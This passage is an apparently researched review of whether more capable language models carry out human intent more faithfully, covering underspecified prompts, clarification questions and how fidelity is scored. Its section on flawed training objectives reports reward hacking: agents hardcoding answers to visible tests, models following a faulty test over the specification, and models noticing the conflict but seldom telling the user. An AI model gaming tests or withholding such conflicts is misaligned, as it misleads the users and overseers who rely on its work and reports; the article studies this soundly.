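# Whether more capable language models carry out human intent more faithfully, and how to measure it

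## What it means to carry out someone's intent

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or actions in response to instructions in ordinary language. People leave a lot out of these instructions. Intent-fidelity is how closely a model's output matches what the person wanted, including the details they did not write down. Researchers disagree about whether intent-fidelity rises as models become more capable, partly because they disagree about what counts as a match.

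*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July" as its running example. Suppose two assistants respond with cheerful day-by-day itineraries that follow the same route through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. The second also schedules outdoor sights for early morning because of the July heat, and opens with a reminder to check the visa rules. Both plans read well. But if the traveller knows nothing about visas and assumed a planner would mention them, only the second plan is what they meant, because a traveller who followed the first could be refused entry.

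The traveller's *intent* is everything they want from the plan, written or not. It breaks down into *requirements*, which someone could check one at a time: seven days, China, July, a visa reminder, and some allowance for the weather. A requirement is *stated* if the prompt contains it and *unstated* otherwise. An instruction is *underspecified*, as Yang and colleagues use the word, when it omits something essential, so that several valid but incompatible outputs fit it. Leaving out the colour of the hotel curtains does not make a request underspecified, because the colour affects nothing the traveller cares about.

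Omission of this kind is normal. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. According to Yang and colleagues, software developers who build products on language models start from a short prompt, add instructions when they see behaviour they dislike, and rely on the model to fill the remaining gaps with common sense. Developers who work this way can easily miss requirements that apply only under certain conditions, as the visa reminder applies only to travel abroad. A task also has no fixed list of requirements, because they depend on the user. For example, a traveller who lives in Shanghai does not need the visa reminder.

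*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) treats intent as a fully specified input, *z*, which the prompt, *x*, describes only in part. Many values of *z* fit the same *x*, and the distribution *p(z | x)* gives the probability of each. This works well for the traveller who knows what they want and typed half of it, but less well for someone who does not know yet. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, note that people often arrive with goals that are incomplete, exploratory or inconsistent. These people may have no finished intent to match until they have seen a draft, so a test that fixes the intent in advance leaves them out.

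### What fidelity is not

The first itinerary might be the better-written plan. Fidelity differs from general quality because an output can have every part that a good example of its kind should have, but with the wrong content in each. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, separates *structural recovery*, whether the output fills a given slot at all, from *intent fidelity*, whether the content of that slot matches what the user specified. For example, a business report may have a section on its audience but describe the wrong audience.

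In Peng's example, a user asks for "a competitor analysis for our B2B enterprise clients" (firms that sell to other firms) and gets a well-formed analysis aimed at the wrong audience. The request mentions the clients but leaves unclear whether they will read the analysis or are the market it describes. *Intent Signal Theory* (2026) gives a clearer example. A user wants an analysis for an enterprise audience, about a business-to-business market, judged by the company's own criteria and written in a tone fit for the board, but types a minimal prompt that includes none of this. The model returns a document that looks complete but uses a generic default for each of the four requirements.

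Such a document may contain no false sentences, which is why Peng distinguishes this failure from hallucination, the invention of facts. A developer can reduce hallucination by letting the model look things up, but the model can't look up which audience a particular user had in mind. An analysis can also be exactly the one the user wanted and still get a competitor's revenue wrong. Warmth is also different from carrying out the user's intent. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of advice from language models, scores progress towards the user's goal separately from supportive language. It has raters imagine the answer without its purely supportive sentences to see how much is left.

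Literal compliance can also be mistaken for carrying out someone's intent. The itinerary without the visa note follows every word of the request. King Midas likewise got what he literally asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

### Levels of wanting

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) includes Midas as one of its cautionary cases. Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, noticed that researchers writing about aligning AI with what people want meant quite different things by "want", and he distinguished six meanings. The table illustrates each with the trip; the travel examples are not Gabriel's.

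| The assistant follows | It does | On the China trip |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | Plans seven days in China in July, and nothing more |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | Adds the visa reminder and plans around the heat |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Fills the week with shopping, as on earlier trips |
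| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | Proposes October, which the traveller would choose if they knew the climate |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | Drops a city so that a tired traveller can rest |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Leaves out an attraction that mistreats animals |

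Gabriel finds a problem with every row of the table. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally, which happens in practice as well as in myth. An artificial player of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, trained to maximise its score, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Acting on intentions avoids this, but a system may need a full grasp of language, culture and institutions to know what people imply. Intentions can also be irrational, misinformed or harmful to others.

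Behaviour is only partial evidence of what someone wants, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices, and it reveals little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities learn to want less. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors, but somebody has to decide how to correct them, and a perfectly informed person can still have cruel aims. Using well-being as the standard avoids several of these objections but does not settle conflicts between people. For example, stealing may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to do it. Gabriel favours principles that combine these elements, and concedes that the hard part is deciding which principles to use and who should choose them.

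Later work has criticized how the scheme handles both preferences and values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers rely heavily on preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, and reports an emerging consensus that this is not enough. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's "values" are too vague to put into practice, and proposes to define them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else.

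Intent-fidelity belongs in the second row. The rows below it are not simply better versions of it, because an assistant can satisfy them and still fail to carry out the person's intent. In the October trip example, an assistant that moves the dates to serve the traveller's informed preferences breaks a stated requirement. It may suggest October, but if it plans for October without telling the traveller, it replaces their intent with its own estimate of what is good for them.

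The border is not sharp, though. Gabriel notes that an assistant may need to understand preferences and values just to work out what an instruction means, and cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are usually partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Preferences often supply the missing details. An assistant that picks a quiet hotel because the traveller has always picked quiet hotels is using preferences (the third row) as evidence of intention (the second), which seems legitimate as long as the traveller can overrule it.

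### Trying and succeeding

An assistant can fail to do what someone wants because it wasn't trying to, or because it tried and failed. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano bases a definition on this difference, calling an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the narrower name "intent alignment" for the same property.

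The apples are a failure of intent-fidelity because H has the wrong fruit. Fidelity is a property of the result, and it depends on both trying and competence. On Christiano's account, an assistant that knows more about H makes fewer mistakes about what H wants, so greater capability should improve results, provided the assistant still tries to do what H wants, which the account does not guarantee. An output seldom shows whether trying or competence failed. A missing visa note looks the same whether the model didn't think of visas or had learned in training that short, upbeat plans score well.

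Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". He doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and finds "what H wants" even more problematic. In his account, an aligned assistant would decide whether to ask H to choose between apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is of the answer and how annoying the interruption would be, though it could misjudge this too.

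### More capable by which measure

*Task capability* is how well a model does a task when the instruction is complete. Dai and colleagues explain that a tester measuring how well a model writes code has to fully specify the problem and the checks, since otherwise the score also reflects how the model interpreted the request. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers report, measure task capability.

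Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It therefore publishes a single index, computed from 41 benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is and crediting models for doing well on the hard ones. The index is a fair summary, but it leaves out a lot of information. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a statistical analysis of the underlying scores, Epoch AI found that one general dimension captured about half of the variation between models. A second, much weaker dimension separated out models, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, that were good at acting on a computer but poorer at vision and advanced mathematics.

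Which model is more capable can depend on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. Neither score measures how well a model does a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such gaps can arise because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

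Model size predicts how well a model works out what someone wants less reliably than the index does. Dai and colleagues gave 14 models a shopping task in which a simulated customer starts with a vague wish and the model must work out which of 15 products the customer means. When the product was fully specified, all 14 scored between 81 and 88 percent. When the wish was vague, they identified the right product between 8 and 54 percent of the time. The best result came from a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The version with 397 billion scored 24 percent. The larger version did better on the study's office and command-line tasks, so size alone does not determine which model does better.

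*Reasoning effort* is the amount of intermediate work a model does before it answers, and users and testers can often set it. Dai and colleagues switched it off or set it as low as each model allowed. For its statistical analysis, Epoch AI kept each model's best score across all settings. The same model name can therefore refer to two setups that perform rather differently, and a reader who compares an index score with a fidelity score may not notice the difference in settings.

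### The InstructGPT result

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established that how developers train a model can outweigh all of this. The modern question also begins with their study. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, and they argued that this is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

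Their remedy had three steps. First, about 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, the team used the second model's predictions as a reward, adjusting the first model by trial and error until its outputs scored well. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

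Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The InstructGPT models also followed explicit limits more often, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and were less likely to attempt the wrong task. Ouyang and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3, because the original test prompts, which customers had written for early InstructGPT models, might have favoured InstructGPT.

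The labelers, however, reported preferences, and they were not the users. They had to guess from the prompt what its writer intended, and the team acknowledged that they may have guessed wrong. The team also told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which removed many of the cases where intent is hardest to recover. The famous comparison was between a small model with this training and a large one without it. It showed that size alone did not determine which model labelers preferred in 2022, but it did not test whether size helps among models that have all had such training, as today's assistants have.

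### Guessing, asking and doing as told

A labeler who prefers one itinerary to another is reacting to several abilities at once. One is what researchers call *intent inference*, the ability to work out which task a person means from an incomplete instruction. An assistant that mentions the visa unprompted, for example, has guessed an unstated requirement. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, formally separate intent inference from carrying out the task, and argue that models assume an "average" user when the prompt leaves out details. An assistant that does this plans well for typical travellers but badly for those with unusual needs.

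A different assistant asks which passport the traveller holds. It has to notice that information is missing and judge that the question is worth the traveller's time, but it doesn't need to be good at guessing. Training can discourage such questions. Liu and colleagues think models answer based on a provisional assumption because developers reward helpfulness and penalise answers that look evasive.

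When a request specifies a seven-day trip, the model can keep to that length without guessing or asking a question. Following explicit requirements like this is the part of fidelity closest to task capability, and the part testers can check with the least disagreement about what the traveller meant.

Different experiments test how well models guess what a user wants, ask questions, and do what they were told, and there is no reason to expect them all to give the same answer. For example, a new *model generation*, the next model in a developer's series, might include a visa reminder that its predecessor left out, but plan a nine-day trip when the user asked for seven days. If the predecessor kept to seven days on the same prompt, the longer trip is a *regression*, meaning that the newer model fails a requirement the older one met.

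## What theory predicts about capability and unstated intent

A model that cannot ask questions has to act on its best reading of the request. Liu and colleagues turn this into a formula. They write *C* for the conversation so far, *I* for what the user wants and *R* for a response, and split the chance of a response into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over every intent the user might have. P(I | C) is the weight the model gives to an intent after reading the conversation, which Liu and colleagues call inference. P(R | I) is the chance that the model produces the response when working from that intent, which they call execution. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.6 to the trip a traveller has in mind, and plans well 90 percent of the time when it works from the right trip. It then produces the right plan about 54 percent of the time,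 or slightly more if a plan for another trip happens to suit the traveller. Perfect execution would raise the 54 percent only to 60 percent.

The formula assumes that once the model has settled on an intent, nothing else in the conversation affects what it writes. That is doubtful in long conversations, where the model's earlier mistakes can carry over into later answers.

### What no model can recover

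Liu and colleagues measure how much a conversation leaves open by its *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty about the intent that remains after someone reads the whole conversation. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the traveller left out a detail and it can't be inferred from the rest of the conversation, rereading does not reduce the uncertainty.

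*Intent Signal Theory* uses a standard result, the data processing inequality, to prove that a model's output cannot contain more information about a missing detail than the prompt and the model's training contain together. This is because the model makes its output from only those two sources. The limit applies to models of any size, but not if the model has a memory of the user, can look things up or gets another turn.

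The proof also assumes, most importantly, that the model can't predict the detail from its training. *Intent Signal Theory* calls predictable details public and the rest private, and acknowledges that the boundary shifts as models improve. A better model may learn that summer visitors to Beijing want to avoid the midday heat, but it won't learn that a particular traveller has a grandmother in Xi'an. The proof can't show how many details are private, so that has to be measured by experiment. In one experiment that *Intent Signal Theory* cites, 68.5 percent of the cases counted as private, and travel planning had the highest share of public details.

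A limit of this kind can be real but very small. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose pain can take any value from 0 to 1 but who reports it on a ten-point scale. Every severity within a band 0.1 wide produces the same report, so a model can do no better than guess the middle of the band. No amount of data or scaling can remove the leftover variance of 0.1² / 12, but the typical error is only about 0.03, less than a third of a point on the patient's scale. The paper also shows that the limit disappears when the prompt fully identifies the task, and that any remaining error then comes from the model's own shortcomings.

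### Four travellers who send the same prompt

The request for a seven-day trip to China in July can show what the limit does and does not rule out. Suppose that 50 percent of the people who send this request want to see the famous sights, 25 percent want to hike in the mountains, 15 percent want to eat well and 10 percent want to visit factories that might supply their business. Each plan suits only one group, and the assistant can write all four plans perfectly. The table shows how often each group gets the right plan.

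| Traveller wants | Share of users | Guesses at random | Guesses in proportion to the shares | Always makes the best guess | Makes the best guess after one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous sights | 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Mountains | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Food | 15% | 25% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Factories | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All users | 100% | 25% | 34.5% | 50% | 75% |

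An assistant that knows nothing about travellers picks one of the four plans at random and is right a quarter of the time. One that knows what share of travellers wants each plan always chooses the famous sights and is right half the time. No assistant can do better from that sentence alone, because all four groups typed it. If the second assistant can first ask "Do you mainly want the famous sights?", it plans the sights for those who say yes and the mountains for everyone else, and is right 75 percent of the time.

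Liu and colleagues call the ambiguity "strictly unresolvable via scaling alone". This is true of the gap between 50 and 100 percent, as long as the conversation stays as it is and the model asks nothing, but a model can close the gap between 25 and 50 percent by learning more about travellers. The argument confuses conditional entropy, which describes the users and can't be changed by training, with P(I | C), which in the formula is the model's own weighting of the intents. That weighting can be much worse than the conversation allows, and training can improve it.

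*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* separates these by dividing a model's expected error into a part that clarification would remove, a part that a better model would remove and a part that neither would. One way to score the error is to penalise a model more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the true answer. On that scale, the random guesser's expected error is 2 bits. Clarification would remove 1.74 bits and a better model the other 0.26. Nothing is left over, because each traveller's wish fully determines the plan. The same 0.26-bit improvement doubles the number of travellers who get the right plan.

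### Does scaling make things worse?

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that a larger model fits the average user more closely, which makes the mismatch with everyone else worse. This is true for the factory visitors, whose chance of a suitable plan falls from 25 percent to zero when the assistant makes the best guess instead of a random one. The hikers and the food lovers lose just as much, so half of all users are worse off. But the sightseers gain 75 points, and the overall success rate doubles. The mismatch therefore grows for people with unusual wishes but shrinks on average.

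Whether a stronger model serves unusual users worse depends on how the weaker model behaves. If the weaker model already plans visits to the famous sights for everyone, a stronger one cannot do any worse for the users who want to visit factories. Liu and colleagues report no experiment that separates typical from unusual users, so this part of their argument is still a prediction.

Their evidence comes mostly from a reanalysis of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. They report that models of every size lose a constant share of their performance, about 60 percent, compared with when they get complete instructions. The original study reports an average loss of 39 percent. In its results, the 15 models kept between 50.5 and 66.1 percent of their performance, with an average of 61 percent. The 60 percent is probably the share kept,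 mistaken for the share lost.

The loss also varied between models in Liu and colleagues' own experiment. GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost model from 2024, lost 38 percent, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost 36 percent, and the much more capable GPT-5.2 lost about 48 percent. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

A more basic problem with this evidence is that the simulated user has revealed every piece of the task by the end of a failed conversation. In the original study, models given the same pieces in a single prompt kept 95.1 percent of their performance. Missing information may explain a bad guess in the first turn, but it cannot explain a wrong answer in the last one, because by then the models had what they needed and failed to use it.

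### The mediator

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose separating the task of inferring what the user wants from the task of carrying it out. A language model they call the Mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which an Assistant then answers. A third component, the Refiner, writes general rules for the Mediator by comparing conversations that failed with complete prompts that succeeded on the same tasks, using five examples for each type of task. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

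On tasks in programming, databases, software commands and arithmetic, this raised the average score from 53.6 to 73.9 for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5 to 72.6 for GPT-5.2 and from 60.8 to 81.9 for DeepSeek. Each model regained more than half of what it had lost compared with complete instructions. Results also varied less between runs. On GPT-4o-mini, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later reached only 56.5, and a plain summary of the conversation reached 54.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said is different from understanding how it bears on the current request.

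The result fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' own theory, though. The Mediator works from the same conversation, plus some rules about how users talk. The rules contain no details of the task, so those details must already have been in the conversation. And if a few general rules recover half the loss, a developer could presumably train a model to follow them without a separate Mediator. They also concede that the simulated users all behave much the same way, so the experiment can't show that the system adapts to individuals.

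### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that can ask questions can learn more than the original prompt tells it, so the limit for that prompt does not bind it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) works out when an assistant should ask. Its assistant keeps a weighted list of what the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the time the question takes from the user. In a travel example, one question raises the success rate by 25 points, so a traveller who finds the question only mildly annoying would want the assistant to ask it. But if the traveller can easily correct a wrong plan, producing one straight away may reveal as much about what they want as asking would.

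The choice of question matters too. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) favours the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce uncertainty the most. For the travellers, "Do you want to hike?" and "Is it sights or mountains, rather than food or factories?" each gain 0.81 bits. But the assistant is right 75 percent of the time after the hiking question and only 65 percent after the other, because it still can't tell a hiker from a sightseer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reject information gain as a guide for this sort of reason. But their method looks only one question ahead, which can be a disadvantage. If the assistant can ask a second question, starting with the broad one identifies every traveller, while starting with hiking identifies only 90 percent of them.

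More capable models won't necessarily ask more questions, because an assistant first has to notice that something is missing. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* tests a score for detecting missing information, based on how much a model's answers change between possible readings of a question. When researchers had deliberately removed information from one of two questions, the score identified the incomplete one 77 to 79 percent of the time. With naturally ambiguous questions, the figure was 60 to 67 percent, where chance is 50. Noticing the gap may not be enough, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort.

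### Better optimisers of the wrong objective

In the theory so far, greater capability improves fidelity on average and at worst serves people with unusual wishes poorly. A different theory, about what developers reward in training, predicts that greater capability can lower fidelity for everyone. Developers can rarely measure what they want, so they train a model on a substitute, or *proxy*, such as a rating or a set of tests. The model can then score well on the proxy in ways that defeat its purpose, which is called *reward hacking*, and a more capable model may find more of these ways.

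Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this systematically with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the true one. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward.

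In one of the traffic cases, the true aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. The networks controlled a car joining a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

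In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. Results from smaller networks would have given little warning of the drop. The other four flawed rewards did no such harm. In the video game, one proxy rewarded the player for surviving without shooting. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score.

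These were small networks trained for one task each, and later results on language models are more mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same learned reward. The larger model gained less from the training but exploited the reward no more than the smaller one, which the researchers found counterintuitive. How strongly developers optimise for the reward may matter more than model size. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives that the effect of errors in the proxy reward grows exponentially as developers relax this penalty.

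A developer can also cause a mismatch deliberately. Mguni and colleagues describe a system that estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but a safety rule caps the probability it may report. For patients at very high risk, the reported probability will be too low, no matter how well the model understands the case or the request.

### Language models and tests that contradict the instructions

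In programming, the proxy is often a set of automated tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told models to put the specification first, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. On one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. More capable models generally passed more often, as Pan and colleagues' work would suggest. The Claude series was an exception, with newer models passing less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

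Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite relation between capability and exploitation. They gave programming agents a specification and visible tests of its separate features, then ran hidden tests of those features in combination. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, though even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it clearly is, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But a weak model that tries and fails to make a database's features work together will also have a large gap, so part of the improvement may be greater skill.

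Even what looks like clear exploitation can be a matter of interpretation. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to ignore punctuation when recognising palindromes, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never followed the faulty test, while GPT-5.6 did so in 86 percent of its attempts.

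In the prompt, however, the models were told to follow the specification and also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed, but not which mattered more. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority, all seven models they tried followed it in all 280 attempts. Much of the apparent cheating therefore depended on an ambiguity in the instructions. This does not fully excuse the models, because GPT-5.6 and the two others in the main experiment that favoured the tests recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95 percent of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27 percent of the time.

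### What the experiments should find

Both theories can be true, since a model may lack information and also have learned to satisfy the wrong judge. But they make different predictions about what happens when a more capable model replaces a weaker one.

| Situation | If missing information is the main obstacle | If a flawed training objective is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is complete | Fidelity rises along with task capability | Fidelity can fall wherever the instruction and the training reward conflict |
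| The instruction is incomplete and the model cannot ask | Average fidelity rises, then levels off | Fidelity can fall, perhaps suddenly |
| The user wants something unusual | Fidelity can fall even while the average rises | The result depends on whose wishes the training rewarded |
| The model can ask | Fidelity can pass the earlier ceiling if the questions are good | Fidelity gains little if training discouraged questions |
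| The user adds the missing detail | The failure largely disappears | The failure can persist |

*Intent Signal Theory* predicts that spelling out private details helps strong models as much as weak ones, but that spelling out public details helps strong models less, because they would have inferred those details anyway. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) reports that weaker models gain the most from explicit instructions overall. This result fits the prediction about public details but cannot test the prediction about private ones.

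A tester can check which theory explains a particular failure by supplying the missing detail. Suppose a new assistant plans a tour of famous sights for a traveller who wanted to visit factories. The tester could add "I am looking for suppliers" to the prompt and run it again. If the assistant then plans factory visits, the missing detail was the obstacle. If it still plans a tour of famous sights, the fault lies in its training or competence.

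## How fidelity is scored and where the scores mislead

Adding "I am looking for suppliers" to the prompt is a useful check only if the tester can tell whether the new plan is right. The tester can easily see that a plan includes factories, but it is harder to tell whether they are the ones this traveller had in mind, because the traveller may never have written that down. Anyone who scores intent-fidelity therefore needs a substitute for knowing what the person wants. The table lists the usual substitutes and what each could catch or miss in a plan for the China trip. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores the outputs of other models.

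| Who or what decides | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller | A pace they dislike, even if they never thought to mention it | The missing visa reminder, if they know nothing about visas |
| Another person | An impractical route | Wishes peculiar to this traveller |
| An LLM judge | An impractical route, across thousands of plans | Wishes peculiar to this traveller, and mistakes the judge would make itself |
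| A checklist of requirements | The missing visa reminder, if it is on the list | Anything nobody listed |
| A full brief that the assistant never saw | Sightseeing for someone whose brief mentions suppliers | Anything the brief leaves vague |
| An automatic test | Nine days instead of seven | Seven badly planned days |

### The person's own verdict

People know their own intent best, but reading outputs can change what they ask for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model that picked out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw faults they had not anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided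 it was enough if most entries were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

Drift makes models harder to compare. These two participants relaxed their standard to fit what one model produced, and they might have kept the strict version if they had graded a better model first. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw, but neither study can separate the two. Outright reversals seem to be rare, though. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with a model's help, and only four conversations contained a real reversal of preference.

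Ratings also vary when the output stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Participants did not know in advance that one idea would appear in both rounds. The reliability of their ratings for that idea was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave it the same rating twice. One person's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be distinguishable from noise.

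Between two rounds of ratings, researchers tuned an AI system to the first round's ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for the change in ratings of an idea included in both rounds. That correction is noisy, since the repeated idea gained only 0.44 points on average, which could be chance. Still, someone who rates this year's model above last year's from memory may partly be recording a change in their own standards. Including an unchanged output in both rounds is a simple way to check for this.

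### Raters who stand in for the user

Most evaluations rely on people who did not write the request. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid raters read pairs of conversations and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying. Two raters agreed 47.4 percent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.189, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) judged programming help on behalf of an imaginary user, and said this was hard when they did not share or understand that user's technical preferences.

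In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters do better when they know who is asking and why. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Maryland, sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to benchmark language models. About 76 percent were open-ended and 18 percent lacked essential information. For 1,881 of the queries, language models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For example, the questions about a five-day trip to Switzerland covered budget, activities and companions. A set of answers, one per question, then described a fictional user.

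Evaluators compared responses from three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the evaluators nor the models had the fictional user's answers. In the second, only the evaluators had them, and in the third, the models also had them before responding. The table gives each model's percentage of wins, and the rest were ties.

| Models compared | Evaluators | Nobody sees the answers | Only evaluators see them | Evaluators and models see them |
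|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Malaviya and colleagues emphasise that context about the user can reverse the ranking of two models. When only the human evaluators received this context, no ranking reversed. Two reversed when the models also received it and wrote new responses, but those reversals show which model makes better use of details it is given, which is a different ability from guessing them. When only LLM judges received the context, the leader changed in all three pairs, although one pair had been almost level. The human comparisons used at most 100 queries per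 pair, so a few votes could change the closer results.

Agreement between human evaluators rose from 66–71 percent without context to 74–76 percent when both they and the models had it. These figures are the average share of evaluators who sided with the majority. Three people choosing at random would average 63 percent if they called a tie a third of the time, and 75 percent if they never did, so without context the human evaluators may have agreed little more than they would have by chance. Context raised human agreement only modestly, and just one of the six gains was statistically significant, compared with all six for the judges. People agreed more, 77–83 percent of the time, on queries where one response met more of the fictional user's requirements than the other.

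Malaviya and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different users. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off, young and middle-aged people best, which fits the idea that models write for an average user. But the judge's ratings matched human ratings only loosely, with correlations of 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income.

### Language models as judges

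Whether an output passes can depend on which model judges it. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models through 500 simulated customer-support conversations based on real call transcripts. Five LLM judges then marked every conversation with the same rubric. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 84.2 percent of the time, but most conversations failed, so judges would often agree by chance. Mean kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.524 across the ten pairs of judges.

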